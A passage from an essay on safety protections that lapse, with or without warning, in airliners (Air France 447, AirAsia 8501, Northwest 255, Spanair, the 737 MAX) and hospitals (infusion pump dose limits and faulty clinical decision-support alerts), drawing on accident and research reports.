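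Many pilots say they deliberately distrust automation. *Trust but Verify* (Bhana, 2010) surveyed 273 pilots at one large airline. Some said they treated the automation as a student or a bad co-pilot, and 85 percent said they flew by hand as much as weather and tiredness allowed. They were often more critical of their colleagues. One pilot who assessed other crews wrote that most of those he flew with did not check the automation against the basic instruments. These accounts can't both be typical of the airline, and people tend to describe their own habits generously. The survey asked about automation in general, so it does not show how much these pilots trusted a hard limit.

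### Coverage gaps in the cockpit

In June 1988 an Air France A320 flew low and slowly past the crowd at an air show in Habsheim, in eastern France, and into the trees beyond the runway. Three people died. The stall protection kept the wing from stalling, but it controls only the angle of attack and cannot supply energy. With the engines at idle, the aircraft was too slow to climb over the trees, however far back the captain pulled the stick.

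Another A320 function, alpha floor, automatically applies full thrust when the angle of attack gets too high. It does not operate below 100 feet, where it could interfere with a landing, and the aircraft passed the crowd at about 30 feet. A crew that expected alpha floor to add thrust at that height would have been mistaken. However, the captain had reportedly planned to disable the function for the display, so the crew may not have been counting on it.

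Gawron's *Automation in Aviation* (2019) reproduces a list of accidents, based on FAA material, that mentions "possible overconfidence in the envelope protection features" in its entry for Habsheim. The French inquiry blamed the very low height, the low and falling speed, the idling engines and the late application of power, and did not include overconfidence among the causes. A pilot might have flown this way because he trusted the stall protection too much, or because he misjudged his height or how long the engines would take to respond.

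The list is more definite about a Scandinavian Airlines DC-10 accident in New York in 1984, recording that investigators cited complacency and over-reliance on automatic systems. It also includes the crash of an Airbus A330 at Toulouse in 1994. During a simulated engine failure, the automation unexpectedly switched to a mode for levelling off at a chosen altitude, which had no protection against raising the nose too far. The aircraft slowed down, and the crew then lost control of it. The entry includes the missing protection in its explanation but does not suggest that the crew had relied on it.

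The crash of Asiana Airlines flight 214 is stronger evidence of a mistaken belief. In July 2013 its Boeing 777 was too high on the approach to San Francisco, and the pilot flying selected a mode that made the autopilot start to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle, which normally adjusts thrust to hold a chosen speed, into a mode that leaves the levers where the pilot put them. The aircraft slowed until it hit the seawall short of the runway, and three people died.

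The cockpit display showed the mode change, but a pilot who did not know what the mode did would have had no reason to read it as a warning. The NTSB's statement of probable cause, which Gawron quotes, includes the pilot's "unintended deactivation of automatic airspeed control", the crew's poor monitoring of speed and their delay in abandoning the approach. The investigators named the crew's fatigue as a contributing factor, along with the complexity of the automation, which Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described inadequately.

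The statement does not describe the crew as overconfident, but the NTSB's detailed findings list reliance on automation as one likely reason for the poor monitoring, along with expectation, workload and fatigue. The pilot's trust in the autothrottle was reasonable given what he thought it did, since it would have held the speed in most modes. Explaining the exception to him would have helped more than telling him to be less complacent.

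Designers can also overestimate what a protection covers. The A320's software prevents reverse thrust in the air by allowing it only when there is weight on the wheels. Rogers explains that when a Lufthansa A320 landed at Warsaw in 1993, it slid on a film of water with too little weight on its wheels for the software to register a landing. The pilots could not use reverse thrust until the aircraft had slowed, and it ran off the end of the runway, killing two people. The investigators recommended studying a way for pilots to override the software and use the braking systems in an emergency. This recommendation addressed the designers' assumptions, and Rogers does not mention pilot overconfidence.

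### Coverage gaps at the bedside

In November 2018, three critical care patients at one English hospital trust received far too much fentanyl from pumps with dose limits. *Procurement, usability and adoption of 'smart' infusion pumps* (2021), an investigation by England's health-safety investigators, HSSIB, reports that in each case someone had entered the wrong concentration when setting up the syringe. A doctor then used the pump to give a single extra dose, and the pump emptied the whole syringe. One patient received about 600 micrograms instead of 25. Staff noticed quickly, and none of the three came to serious harm.

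A pump calculates the volume of liquid to deliver by dividing the requested dose by the concentration set on the pump. If the true concentration is 24 times that setting, a request for 25 micrograms delivers 600. The dose limit cannot catch this error because the pump compares the limit with the requested 25 micrograms, which is a normal dose.

The trust had believed the drug library would make it easier to catch errors such as miscalculations. Its pharmacist first set one standard concentration of fentanyl for all three units. During testing, two senior nurses pointed out that one unit used a different concentration, so the trust decided to let users enter the concentration themselves, which created the gap. The manufacturer had also assumed that only nurses would operate the pumps, so the doctors received no scenario-based training on them.

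HSSIB attributed the overdoses to these decisions and to how the pumps had to be set up. It did not conclude that the doctors had trusted the limits too much, but it did find that the people buying the pumps had unwarranted confidence in them. In the four trusts it studied, purchasing documents treated the dose limits as an added benefit and did not assess their risks. Some repeated manufacturers' claims that the pumps would reduce medication errors, but the investigators found no robust evidence for this. Nurses who expect the pump to catch errors may have learned to do so from their employers.

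A pump can also check a dose against the wrong set of limits. PSQH describes pump software that lets a hospital create up to ten profiles for different areas of care, each with its own drugs and limits. The nurse chooses a profile when setting up the pump. Suppose the profile for an ordinary ward caps a sedative at 5 milligrams an hour, while the intensive care profile allows 15 because those patients are on ventilators. A ward nurse who has chosen the intensive care profile and types 12 instead of 1.2 gets no alert, because 12 is within the limit the hospital set for ventilated patients.

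*Safe Use of Smart Pumps*, from Hospital Prescriber's Letter, says that pumps may miss some errors, such as the choice of an intensive care library for a ward patient. *Ensure Safe Use of Smart Infusion Pumps*, from the Oregon Patient Safety Commission, confirms that related errors have harmed patients. Since 2012, Oregon hospitals have reported adverse events in which the pump did not contain the right library for a newborn, a child or an adult. The commission lists this as a cause alongside missing libraries and staff who misunderstood the pump's confirmation screens, but does not say whether anyone had expected the pump to stop the dose. An investigator could find out by asking the nurse, soon after the event, what she thought would happen if she typed the wrong number.

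## Protections that lapsed with a warning

When a display shows that a protection is off, the operator can in principle do by hand what the protection did. The crews of Air France 447 and Indonesia AirAsia 8501 both had such a warning. Each crew then stalled an aircraft that could still fly, and neither recovered from the stall.

### Air France 447

On the night of 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 with 228 people aboard was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet. The captain had gone to rest and left two co-pilots at the controls. Searchers recovered the flight recorders from the seabed 23 months later. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, reconstructs the last minutes of the flight from their data.

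An airliner measures its speed with pitot probes, small forward-facing tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. Ice crystals probably blocked all three of the A330's probes for up to a minute. The speed shown on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. Because the measured speeds no longer agreed, the autopilot disconnected and the flight control computers switched from normal law to a version of alternate law with no stall protection.

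| Seconds after the autopilot disconnected | Displays and warnings | The crew |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | Autopilot alarm, two very short stall warnings | The pilot flying takes over and pulls the nose up |
| 11 | Messages about failed systems | The other pilot calls out the loss of the speeds, then "alternate law protections" |
| About 30 | Left-hand speed display correct again | The pilot flying pushes forward, at his colleague's request, but too little to stop the climb |
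| 46 | Continuous stall warning begins | The pilot flying selects full thrust and pulls the nose up |
| About 100 | Stall warning stops, although the aircraft is deep in the stall | The captain has just returned |
| 263 | | The aircraft hits the sea |

The crew noticed the lapse and said so aloud within seconds. But the central failure display read "PROT LOST", although the protection against excessive load factor still worked, and the message did not indicate that the aircraft could now stall. Another line gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which the BEA thought could lead a crew to fear flying too fast. No message showed that the measured speeds disagreed, although the computers had detected this and it had caused everything else.

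At cruising height, the angle of attack was only about 1.5 degrees below the level that sets off the stall warning. The pilot flying raised the nose to 11 degrees in ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute. The engines cannot sustain such a climb at that height, so the aircraft lost speed as it rose. If we ignore thrust and drag, an A330 that starts at a typical true airspeed of 461 knots slows to about 380 knots after climbing 3,000 feet. The BEA's simulation suggests that if the pilot had not touched the stick, the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left but kept roughly the same height.

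The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither co-pilot mentioned it. It then stopped because the computers treat angle-of-attack readings as invalid and silence the warning when measured speed is below 60 knots. The crew had little chance of working this out. When the pilot flying pushed the nose down, the readings became valid and the warning came back. At least twice, he responded by pulling up, and it stopped again. The stall warning had lapsed without notice during the lapse that was announced, which made pushing the nose down seem wrong when it was the correct action.

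The pilot also lacked a cue that older, conventional airliners give. In those aircraft, pilots have to pull harder and harder to hold the nose up as the speed falls towards a stall. An A330 in this form of alternate law needs no extra pull and can slow into a stall without anyone touching the stick. Regulators had accepted this because of the protections, which were lost on this flight. The BEA thought the missing cue could have contributed to the pilot's failure to recognise the stall.

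### Whether the pilot thought the aircraft could not stall

The BEA says only that the pilot flying may not have been fully aware of the change to alternate law, and "may therefore have embraced the common belief that the aeroplane could not stall". If so, a stall warning would have made no sense to him. The passage cites no survey of how common the belief was, and the pilot said nothing on the recording that expresses it.

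The investigators similarly suggest that his colleague may have dismissed the first short warnings because he thought the aircraft was still in normal law. This is plausible, because he did not call out the change of law until a few seconds after them. The same explanation is less plausible for the continuous warning half a minute later, unless he had forgotten what the new law meant.

The recording gives more support to another possibility, that the pilot flying mistakenly thought the aircraft was going too fast. Nearly a minute after the continuous warning began, he said he had the impression that they "have speed". He then pulled the thrust back to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes. The aircraft's shaking may have encouraged this belief, because pilots' training material linked shaking with excessive speed as well as with stalls. A pilot who fears going too fast will also pull the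 nose up, so his inputs alone aren't enough to tell which belief he held.

The BEA's final list of causes includes six possible reasons why the crew did not act on the warning. One is the difficulty of understanding what alternate law implies when the stall protection is gone. The list of causes does not include a belief that the aircraft could not stall.

Other crews had coped with the same kind of failure. The BEA studied 13 earlier cases of unreliable speed in cruise on the A330 and the similar A340. In all 13, the autopilot disconnected and the aircraft changed to alternate law. The stall warning sounded in nine. No aircraft left its flight envelope. The investigators left out several other known events for lack of data.

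These crews succeeded, but the BEA found no sign that any of them had applied the official procedure. Most kept a normal cruising attitude or descended. In a separate comparison of 17 similar events, many crews noticed the stall warning but thought it inconsistent with their situation. Distrust of the warning was evidently common, but it was fatal only when the pilot also kept pulling the nose up.

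### AirAsia 8501

In December 2014, an Airbus A320 flying from Surabaya to Singapore crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 162 people aboard. The trouble began with a fault in the rudder travel limiter, which restricts how far the rudder can move at high speed. The insurance journal Carrier Management (2015) reports that investigators found 23 rudder system faults in maintenance records from the previous 12 months. Flying's *AirAsia QZ8501 Crash* traces the limiter fault to a cracked solder joint.

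The limiter failed three times in about 12 minutes. Each time, a chime sounded, a caution light came on, and the captain cleared the fault by using buttons to switch two computers off and on, following the instructions on the display. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2015) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, records that after the fourth failure one of the computers lost electrical power, and the other lost power 17 seconds later. According to *Flying*, a crew member had pulled a circuit breaker, which was not the recommended procedure. The pilots' handbook warned against resetting more than one computer at a time unless instructed to do so.

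With both computers off, the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft changed to alternate law and the rudder moved about two degrees to the left. The aircraft rolled left at six degrees a second. Neither pilot moved a sidestick for nine seconds, and the bank reached 54 degrees.

The aircraft then climbed steeply to 38,000 feet and stalled. The Independent reports that the captain called "pull down", which could mean either pulling the stick back or lowering the nose. He pushed his stick forward while the co-pilot pulled his back. The two sticks on an Airbus do not move together, and the computers add the pilots' inputs unless one of them presses a takeover button. The air-freight magazine Payload Asia reports that the flight recorder showed no sign that the co-pilot had tried to lower the nose to recover.

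This crew were trying to clear a nuisance message about the rudder, and in doing so they almost certainly caused the lapse accidentally. The new message reported a fault in "FAC 1+2", the two computers they had been resetting, and its procedure called for the same buttons they had already used three times. They could easily have read it as more of the same problem.

### The training manual for protected aircraft

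The Airbus training manual used at AirAsia had a short section on abnormal attitudes. It said that an aircraft was very unlikely to reach one because the computers would react long before. It concluded that the effectiveness of fly-by-wire and the control laws "eliminate the need for upset recovery maneuvers to be trained on protected ...". An upset is an unintended departure from the attitudes and speeds that pilots normally experience, such as a bank of more than 45 degrees.

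The argument that the protection makes the training unnecessary is sound while the aircraft is in normal law. In alternate law, the protection is reduced or gone, so this is when pilots most need the skill that the manual excused them from practising. Airbus explained in its safety magazine in January 2011, in an article that KNKT reprints, that in alternate and direct law the pilot has to guard against the stall, using the warning or the shaking of the aircraft as a cue.

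The manual included a stall recovery procedure that began with pushing the nose down. AirAsia also had an upset recovery syllabus, with simulator exercises for a high nose, a low nose and a steep bank. But the airline told the investigators that the crew of 8501 had not received this training on the A320 simulator. The Independent quotes the report's explanation that the training "was not required according to the Airbus Flight Crew Training Manual".

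In September 2009, three months after the Air France crash, Airbus advised airlines to include manual flying at high altitude in their next simulator course, in both normal and alternate law. Air France added such a session that summer, which included an approach to the stall. Many regulators later required upset training, but Payload Asia reports that Indonesia's did not.

After the AirAsia crash, Indonesian investigators recommended that Airbus make recovery training mandatory for all pilots of its aircraft, according to Carrier Management. AirAsia Indonesia said it had upgraded its pilot training, the news site Coconuts reported in *AirAsia Indonesia says upgrades training, enhances safety after QZ8501 crash*.

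The manual is direct evidence that the manufacturer and the airline relied on a protection, but not that the two pilots did. This reliance resembles the unwarranted confidence that HSSIB found among the people buying infusion pumps. It is harder to judge whether the training would have saved the flight. The BEA pointed out that simulator exercises of the time used scenarios pilots knew in advance, so they gave no practice in dealing with surprise.

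### Hospitals without their computers

When a hospital's electronic records go down, the lapse is obvious to the staff because they have to write orders on paper. In May 2024, a ransomware attack locked Ascension, a chain of about 140 American hospitals, out of its records for weeks. In June, KFF Health News and NPR reported that a neonatal nurse in Wichita had nearly given a baby the wrong dose of a narcotic because the paper medication record was hard to read. An intensive care nurse in the same city nearly gave a critically ill patient the wrong drug when she could not scan it as usual.

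Both nurses knew that the checks were off, and both caught the mistake. The neonatal nurse, who had two decades of experience on his unit, had trouble with the paper record but did not expect a computer to step in. An outage removes legible orders and barcodes as well as dose limits and allergy warnings, so the extra errors can't all be attributed to the missing warnings. Hospitals have had long outages since then, including one in May 2025, when another ransomware attack cut off the records of Kettering Health, a hospital group in Ohio, for about two weeks.

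Nurses' accounts of near-misses to reporters can't show how much more often errors happen during an outage. Larsen, Fong and colleagues (2018), in *Implications of electronic health record downtime*, searched 80,381 safety reports from American hospitals and found 76 that explicitly described an event during downtime. Of these, 37 concerned laboratory tests and 11 concerned medication. In 35, staff had not followed a downtime procedure or had none to follow. The low total does not mean downtime is safe, since systems are down for only a small part of the year and busy staff may not file reports.

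The prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues gives a better idea of the size of the effect on medication errors. The students without alerts missed about half of the dangerous orders, even though they knew that nothing was checking their work. They had not spent years with the software, so their errors reflect the difficulty of the task rather than a loss of skill.

### Why the announcements failed

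In the cockpit, the announcement competed with other signals for the crew's attention. On the Air France flight, 46 seconds passed between the autopilot disconnecting and the continuous stall warning. For 34 of those seconds, an alert sounded because the aircraft had left its chosen altitude. The failure display had room for seven lines, and its contents kept changing as new messages took priority. One co-pilot spent much of this time reading the messages out, when he could have been watching the climb. When the second computer failed on the AirAsia flight, the crew received their sixth caution in 15 minutes.

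The BEA cites laboratory research in which people under a heavy workload failed to take in alarms, especially when a sound conflicted with what they could see. The Air France stall warning had no visual counterpart, because the marker that normally shows the stall speed had disappeared when the speed data was lost. The BEA recommended that the European regulator determine when a stall warning should also have a dedicated visual signal.

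Even a crew that reads the message has to work out what it means for the flight. "Alternate law" is the name of a mode, and "FAC 1+2 FAULT" identifies two computers. To infer from either that pulling the stick back can now stall the aircraft, a pilot must remember a table of control laws while flying by hand. With the pump banner imagined earlier, "no dose limits", the nurse doesn't have to make that inference. A cockpit equivalent might read "stall protection off", though it would still need space among the other messages.

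After the message, people need a skill that the protection has allowed them to leave unused. Neither Air France co-pilot had trained in flying by hand at high altitude. They had practised stalls in a simulator at about 10,000 feet, where the margin before the stall warning is wider, and had known the warning was coming. A pilot in cruise must use small, gentle inputs, which pilots who have flown by hand only near the ground have had little chance to learn.

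A legality check could fail in a similar way. Suppose it loses its data feed on where civilians are sheltering, and the screen shows "collateral module degraded". A commander would need to notice this message among many others, realise that the casualty estimate now rests on last week's data, and have staff who can still make an estimate by hand. This is an inference from cockpits, and an important difference is that a commander can often postpone a strike while he works out what a message means, whereas a pilot has to keep flying.

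### Whether startle and confusing instruments are enough

Both accidents might have happened without anyone relying too much on a protection. In both, the autopilot disconnected without notice and the instruments were confusing, and in the Air France case this happened at night.

Startle alone can't explain several minutes of wrong inputs. KNKT cites research in which a sudden shock disrupted a skilled manual task but performance returned to normal within five to ten seconds. This fits the nine seconds without any input on the AirAsia flight well, but not the stall that followed. The BEA likewise found it easy to understand why the Air France pilot first pulled back sharply, but much harder to understand why he kept pulling. Stress, unlike startle, can last as long as the threat does.

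Confusing instruments could explain why the pilot kept the nose up. The flight director, a pair of bars that shows the pilot where to steer, disappeared when the airspeed readings failed and then came back by itself. Around the time of the continuous stall warning, the bars indicated a climb. The pilot may have followed them, since their return would have suggested that the flight director was working again. Together with the fear of flying too fast and a warning that stopped when he pulled back, this gave him several reasons to hold the nose up even if he did not believe the aircraft was stall-proof.

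An older accident supports this explanation. In December 1974, ice blocked the pitot probes of a Northwest Airlines Boeing 727 climbing out of New York. The 727 had no envelope protection for its crew to rely on. The crew saw their indicated speed rising, pulled the nose up and mistook the stall warning for a sign that they were flying too fast. The aircraft stalled and all three people aboard died.

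Most A330 crews who lost their airspeed readings kept control, and they flew the same protected aircraft as the Air France crew, so neither startle and bad displays nor reliance on the protections usually causes a crash on its own. In 2003, a crew of the Brazilian airline TAM reacted to iced probes almost as the Air France pilot did. Both TAM pilots pulled up, one of them as far as the stick would go. But when the stall warning sounded, they pushed the nose down hard, and their altitude varied by less than 600 feet. The BEA does not establish why the TAM crew obeyed the warning and the Air France crew did not.

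The evidence of overreliance is therefore stronger in the pilots' training than in their beliefs. Under Airbus's manual, pilots of protected aircraft did not have to practise upset recovery, and under the rules of the time, the Air France co-pilots could fly the Atlantic without having trained to fly by hand at cruising altitude. Both crews would have been badly prepared even if every pilot had fully understood what alternate law meant.

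## Protections that failed without a sign

The Air France and AirAsia crews saw failure messages on their displays. Other crews, and many doctors, have lost a protection without any change on their displays. Some of these lapses ended in a crash within hours, and others went unnoticed in hospitals for years.

### The take-off warning at Detroit

Airliners take off with their flaps and slats extended. These movable surfaces at the back and front of the wing give it more lift at low speed. If the crew of an MD-82 push the throttles forward with the flaps or slats in the wrong position, a horn sounds and a recorded voice names the problem.

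On 16 August 1987, the crew of Northwest Airlines flight 255 skipped the checklist that covers the flaps and slats, and began their take-off from Detroit with both retracted. No warning sounded. The aircraft climbed about 45 feet, struck a light pole and crashed, according to the FAA's account, *McDonnell Douglas DC-9*. The crash killed 154 of the 155 people aboard and two people on the ground. The NTSB found in *Northwest Airlines Flight 255, McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82, N312RC* that the aircraft would have cleared the pole by 500 feet with only its slats extended.

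The investigators worked out from the cockpit voice recording that the take-off warning had lost its electrical power. When an MD-82 stalls, two units say "stall" slightly out of step, so the crew hear an echo. The Detroit recording had no echo, so only one unit had sounded. The silent unit shared a power supply with the take-off warning, and that supply drew its current through a single circuit breaker behind the captain's seat.

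The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1988), a letter to the FAA, gives three possible reasons why the breaker passed no current. Someone may have pulled it to silence a nuisance alarm, it may have tripped without the crew noticing, or tarnish on its contacts may have blocked the current while it looked closed. The evidence did not settle which explanation was right. In 1989 the manufacturer, which had an obvious interest in the first explanation, asked the NTSB to reopen the case. It alleged that pilots had pulled a warning breaker on another MD-80 two days before the crash (Los Angeles Times, *The Nation*, 1989).

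The warning had been out for only a short time. A Northwest pilot riding in the cockpit had heard it work after the aircraft landed at Saginaw, its last stop before Detroit. The aircraft left Saginaw at 18:53 and crashed at 20:46. Before the aircraft left the gate at Detroit, the first officer took about two seconds to check the breaker panels behind the captain.

The warning unit had a "fail" light to tell mechanics when the unit needed replacing. It came on only for faults inside the unit, not for a loss of outside power. But the failure analysis that the FAA had approved when it certified the aircraft showed the light coming on when power was lost, and the light did so in the simulators where pilots trained. The Detroit Free Press reported that a witness for the manufacturer called the analysis "clearly in error" and could not explain the simulators' behavior. A pilot trained in one of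 these simulators had good reason to believe that the warning unit had power whenever the light was off.

After the crash, the FAA sought a cockpit light to indicate such failures, at about $1,050 per aircraft, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA Seeks Takeoff Alarm Lights for Commercial Jets*. But an FAA team concluded that the real problem was false alarms, which gave crews a reason to pull the breaker. Advancing either throttle could set off the warning, so it often sounded when crews taxied on one engine. In 1990 the FAA ordered a change so the warning would sound only when both throttles were forward. This removed the false alarms, but a broken switch on either throttle could now keep the warning silent.

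### The same silence at Madrid

In August 2008, the crew of a Spanair MD-82 took off from Madrid with the flaps and slats retracted, again without a warning, and 154 of the 172 people aboard died. The crash destroyed evidence, and investigators never established why the warning failed. CIAIAC's *Accident involving a McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82 (MD-82) aircraft, registration EC-HFP*, approved in 2011, discusses a broken throttle switch as one possible cause. The investigators ruled out the loss of power that occurred at Detroit, because the echo missing from that recording was present on the Madrid one.

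When the crew first taxied out, a gauge had shown the outside air at up to 104°C, a possible clue that the take-off warning was not working. The reading was high because the heater on the temperature probe was running on the ground, when it should run only in flight. In flight, one relay (an electrically operated switch) turns the heater on and the take-off warning off, so a relay stuck in its flight position would explain both faults.

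The investigators recovered the relay and found that the heater's contacts had at some point fused together and then separated. But when they clamped one set of contacts shut, the others still worked, so this fault would not have silenced the warning. A failed coil would have affected both the heater and the warning, but the coil worked in tests, and other equipment on the same power circuit had worked correctly on the ground. The relay probably explains the hot probe but may have had nothing to do with the warning.

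Nobody knows when the warning stopped working. Spanair required crews to test it only once a day or when both pilots changed, according to the travel site Euroresidentes' *Spanair did not apply routine safety checks on warning systems*, though the manufacturer advised a test at every stopover. If the crew tested it that morning before leaving Barcelona at 08:55, it failed within the next five and a half hours. The flight recorder also showed six episodes of probe heating on the ground in the preceding days, none of them before the first flight of the day. If the relay had been disabling the warning during those episodes, a daily test before the first flight would not have detected the fault.

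A year earlier, an MD-83 had taken off from Lanzarote with its flaps and slats retracted and rolled at least 60 degrees each way before the crew regained control. The take-off warning was off because a tripped breaker had put some of the aircraft's systems into flight mode on the ground. CIAIAC (2022) reports that the crew had trouble finding the breaker because the white band that marks a tripped one had turned grey with handling.

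A working alarm might not have saved the Detroit and Madrid flights. In 1999, the crew of a Boeing 737 in Buenos Aires heard the take-off warning but carried on with their flaps retracted, and 67 people died. The Los Angeles Times' *Poor Pilot Procedure Ruled Cause of Crash Fatal to 156* reports that the NTSB accepted only that the Detroit crash "might have been averted" if the alarm had sounded.

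### Frozen sensors at Perpignan

The stall protection on an Airbus depends on sensors on the outside of the fuselage that measure the angle of attack. In November 2008, an A320 took off from Perpignan in southern France on a flight to check its systems before a German airline returned it to Air New Zealand, which had leased it out. Three days earlier, workers had rinsed dust off the aircraft, probably without covering the sensors properly. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, which drew on the BEA's final report, water inside two of the three sensors froze at about 32,000 feet. Those two sensors stuck at 4.2 and 3.7 degrees, which are normal readings for cruising flight.

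On the Air France flight, the computers switched to alternate law because the speed readings disagreed. At Perpignan the two frozen sensors gave closely matching readings, so the aircraft stayed in normal law, and the crew did not know that its stall protection could no longer work.

Between half an hour and an hour later, the crew tested that protection. Airbus's procedure required them to test it above 10,000 feet, after reviewing the speed at which each function should act, so that they could stop the test if a function did not act. They began at about 4,000 feet, during an approach to land, without reviewing the speeds. The captain pulled his stick all the way back and waited for the protection to act. At 99 knots, the third sensor, which had not frozen, set off the stall warning.

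The captain applied full thrust and pushed the nose down. But the computers had already moved the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable surface at the tail, fully nose-up. As the aircraft rolled and pitched, the control law changed to direct, and the crew had to adjust the stabiliser by hand. A message about this appeared on their displays, but they did not act on it. The aircraft hit the sea 62 seconds after the first stall warning, killing all seven people aboard.

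The BEA, in its statement of cause reprinted by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, aptly called the manoeuvre an "improvised demonstration". A test pilot expects that a protection may fail and decides beforehand when to abandon the test. The BEA found that this crew's programme, which was written for test pilots, led them to carry out checks without knowing what the checks were for.

### The sensor alert on the 737 MAX

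Boeing intended every 737 MAX to display "AOA DISAGREE" when its two angle-of-attack sensors gave clearly different readings. But the display software linked this alert to an optional gauge that most airlines had not bought. A US House committee reported in 2020 that the alert did not work on about 80 percent of the fleet. Boeing discovered the error in 2017, within months of the first deliveries. It judged that the error did not affect safety and planned to correct it in a later software update. Boeing informed airlines and the FAA only after a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people.

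On that aircraft, one sensor read about 21 degrees too high. An automatic function called MCAS relied on that sensor alone and repeatedly pushed the nose down. The alert would not have stopped MCAS, and the crew already had several other warnings. It might have helped more the day before, when a different crew had the same fault and landed safely. KNKT found that because the alert never appeared, that crew could not report it and the mechanics could not use it to find the bad sensor. The alert was also missing on the Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX that crashed in March 2019, killing 157 people.

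### Four faulty alerts at a Boston hospital

Hospital alerts can stay broken for much longer, because a missing alert rarely leads to anything as conspicuous as a crash. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated four faults in the electronic records at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. They estimated the number of missing or extra alerts by comparing each faulty period with the normal pattern before and after it.

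| Alert | Fault | Estimated effect | Duration | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients taking amiodarone | The drug's internal code changed, but the rule did not | 9,774 alerts missing | 39 months | A demonstration went wrong |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Someone added two conditions that no child could meet | 176,708 alerts missing | 850 days | Researchers graphed past alerts |
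| Reminders across the whole system | A software upgrade | 859,182 extra alerts | A few days | Users reported it immediately |
| Antiplatelet drugs, such as aspirin, for heart patients | An outside drug-classification service failed after a restart | 69,592 extra alerts | 19 days | Users reported it almost immediately |

Amiodarone treats irregular heartbeats but can damage the thyroid, so the hospital wanted patients on it to have a thyroid test every year. The alert appeared if a patient had taken the drug for at least a year and had no test result from the past year. In November 2009, the drug's code in the records changed from 40 to 7099, but the alert's rule still checked for 40.

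At first this made no difference. Patients already on the drug kept the old code and still triggered the alert, and new patients would not have needed a test for a year. After that, the number of alerts declined slowly, as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug and others started it. In February 2013, one of the researchers was showing the alert to colleagues from outside the hospital when it failed to appear for several test patients. The hospital fixed the alert the next day.

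The discovery prompted the team to graph the daily counts of all 201 active alerts. The graphs showed that an alert for lead testing, which Massachusetts law requires regularly for young children, had almost stopped in 2009 and returned in 2011. Similar alerts for children aged one, three and four had continued as normal.

The staff's change log showed no edits to this rule since 2006. The software's automatic log did show edits, but a fault in it made their order and dates impossible to reconstruct. The researchers then had old backup tapes restored and found two extra conditions in the rule, one for the patient's sex and one for smoking status. Whoever added them had not specified which values to accept, so no child matched. The researchers suspect that an engineer had meant to edit a different rule. Somebody later removed the conditions, again without recording the change.

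These figures do not show how many children missed a lead test, because the same alert can appear several times for one patient and a doctor may order the test without an alert. Wright and colleagues did not measure harm. *Where Does Responsibility Lie*, a legal analysis from 2022, notes that flawed decision support has harmed some patients, but it does not report how often the cause was an alert that failed to appear.

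### How common these faults are

The same study included a survey of 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors who oversee clinical software at American hospitals. Twenty-seven had experienced at least one malfunction, and 19 had them at least once a year. None was totally confident that the hospital's procedures would catch every malfunction before it reached users. The respondents were volunteers from a professional mailing list, and people with a malfunction to report may have been more likely to answer. The survey also did not separate missing alerts from false ones.

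In *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, Wright, Ai and colleagues (2017) gathered 68 cases from 14 American healthcare organisations. In 33 cases the alert appeared when it should not have, and in 18 it failed to appear when it should have. The rest displayed the wrong text or action, or slowed the system down. In more than half of the 68 cases, the alert had been faulty since it went into use. These numbers probably understate the share of silent failures, because the researchers could count only malfunctions that somebody had found, and users had reported 37 of the 68.

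More recent work has found similar faults. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine, including missing and false alerts, that arose from how the software recorded how a drug enters the body, such as by mouth or through the skin. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes a suicide-risk alert for nurses that relied on old entries in a patient's problem list, such as depression, instead of the reason for admission. Nurses could at least see that this alert was appearing for the wrong patients.

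### Faulty data from another hospital

A hospital can lose a protection through an error made somewhere else. In March 2024, the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs reported on the department's new records system, which it was installing a few hospitals at a time. Hospitals on the old system check for drug interactions and allergies against a shared database, and the new system was supposed to send its prescriptions there. A coding error gave some of those prescriptions the wrong drug identifiers. A doctor at an old-system hospital could therefore order a drug and see no warning, without knowing that the software had checked it against an incorrect list.

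The inspector general estimated that the records of about 250,000 veterans might be affected. A correction in April 2023 fixed new prescriptions but not those already in the database. In one case, a pharmacist at an old-system site could not see a patient's latest prescription for prednisone, a steroid the patient needed for an adrenal disorder. The patient fell ill five days after admission.

Data can also go out of date. When a hospital changes the dose limits in its infusion pumps, it often sends them the new drug library over a wireless network. Many pumps start using it only after someone restarts them. A pump in constant use, or one in a cupboard out of range, can keep the old limits long after the pharmacy believes it has replaced them. Suppose the hospital lowers the hard limit for a sedative from 15 milligrams an hour to 10 after a patient is injured. If a nurse then enters 12, an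 updated pump will block the dose, but one with the old limits will not. Military target data can become outdated in the same way.

### Where the faults begin

In several of these cases, the protection itself was in working order, and the fault lay in something it depended on, such as a circuit breaker, a frozen sensor or a code number in another department's database. The Detroit warning unit was dented in the crash but worked perfectly when investigators installed it in another aircraft. The amiodarone rule ran every day as its designers had written it. The people who changed the code or rinsed the aircraft had no reason to think about the protections.

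In other cases, somebody had changed or mishandled the rule itself, as with the lead test. In the collection of 68 malfunctions, one organisation switched on its flu-vaccine reminder by hand each year, but in two years the person responsible was on leave and nobody did it. Ten of the 68 malfunctions came from defects in the records software, which nearly always appeared during upgrades. Seven more arose when staff moved rules from one computer environment to another, for example from a test system to the one used for patients.

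Such a fault can cause silence or a false alarm, depending on which part of the rule it affects. The amiodarone alert appears when a patient takes the drug and has not had a recent thyroid test. If the pharmacy changes the drug's code, the software no longer finds the drug, and the alert disappears. If the laboratory changes the test's code, the software no longer finds the test, and doctors get reminders about patients they have just tested. They will probably complain, so the laboratory's mistake gets corrected, while the pharmacy's may not.

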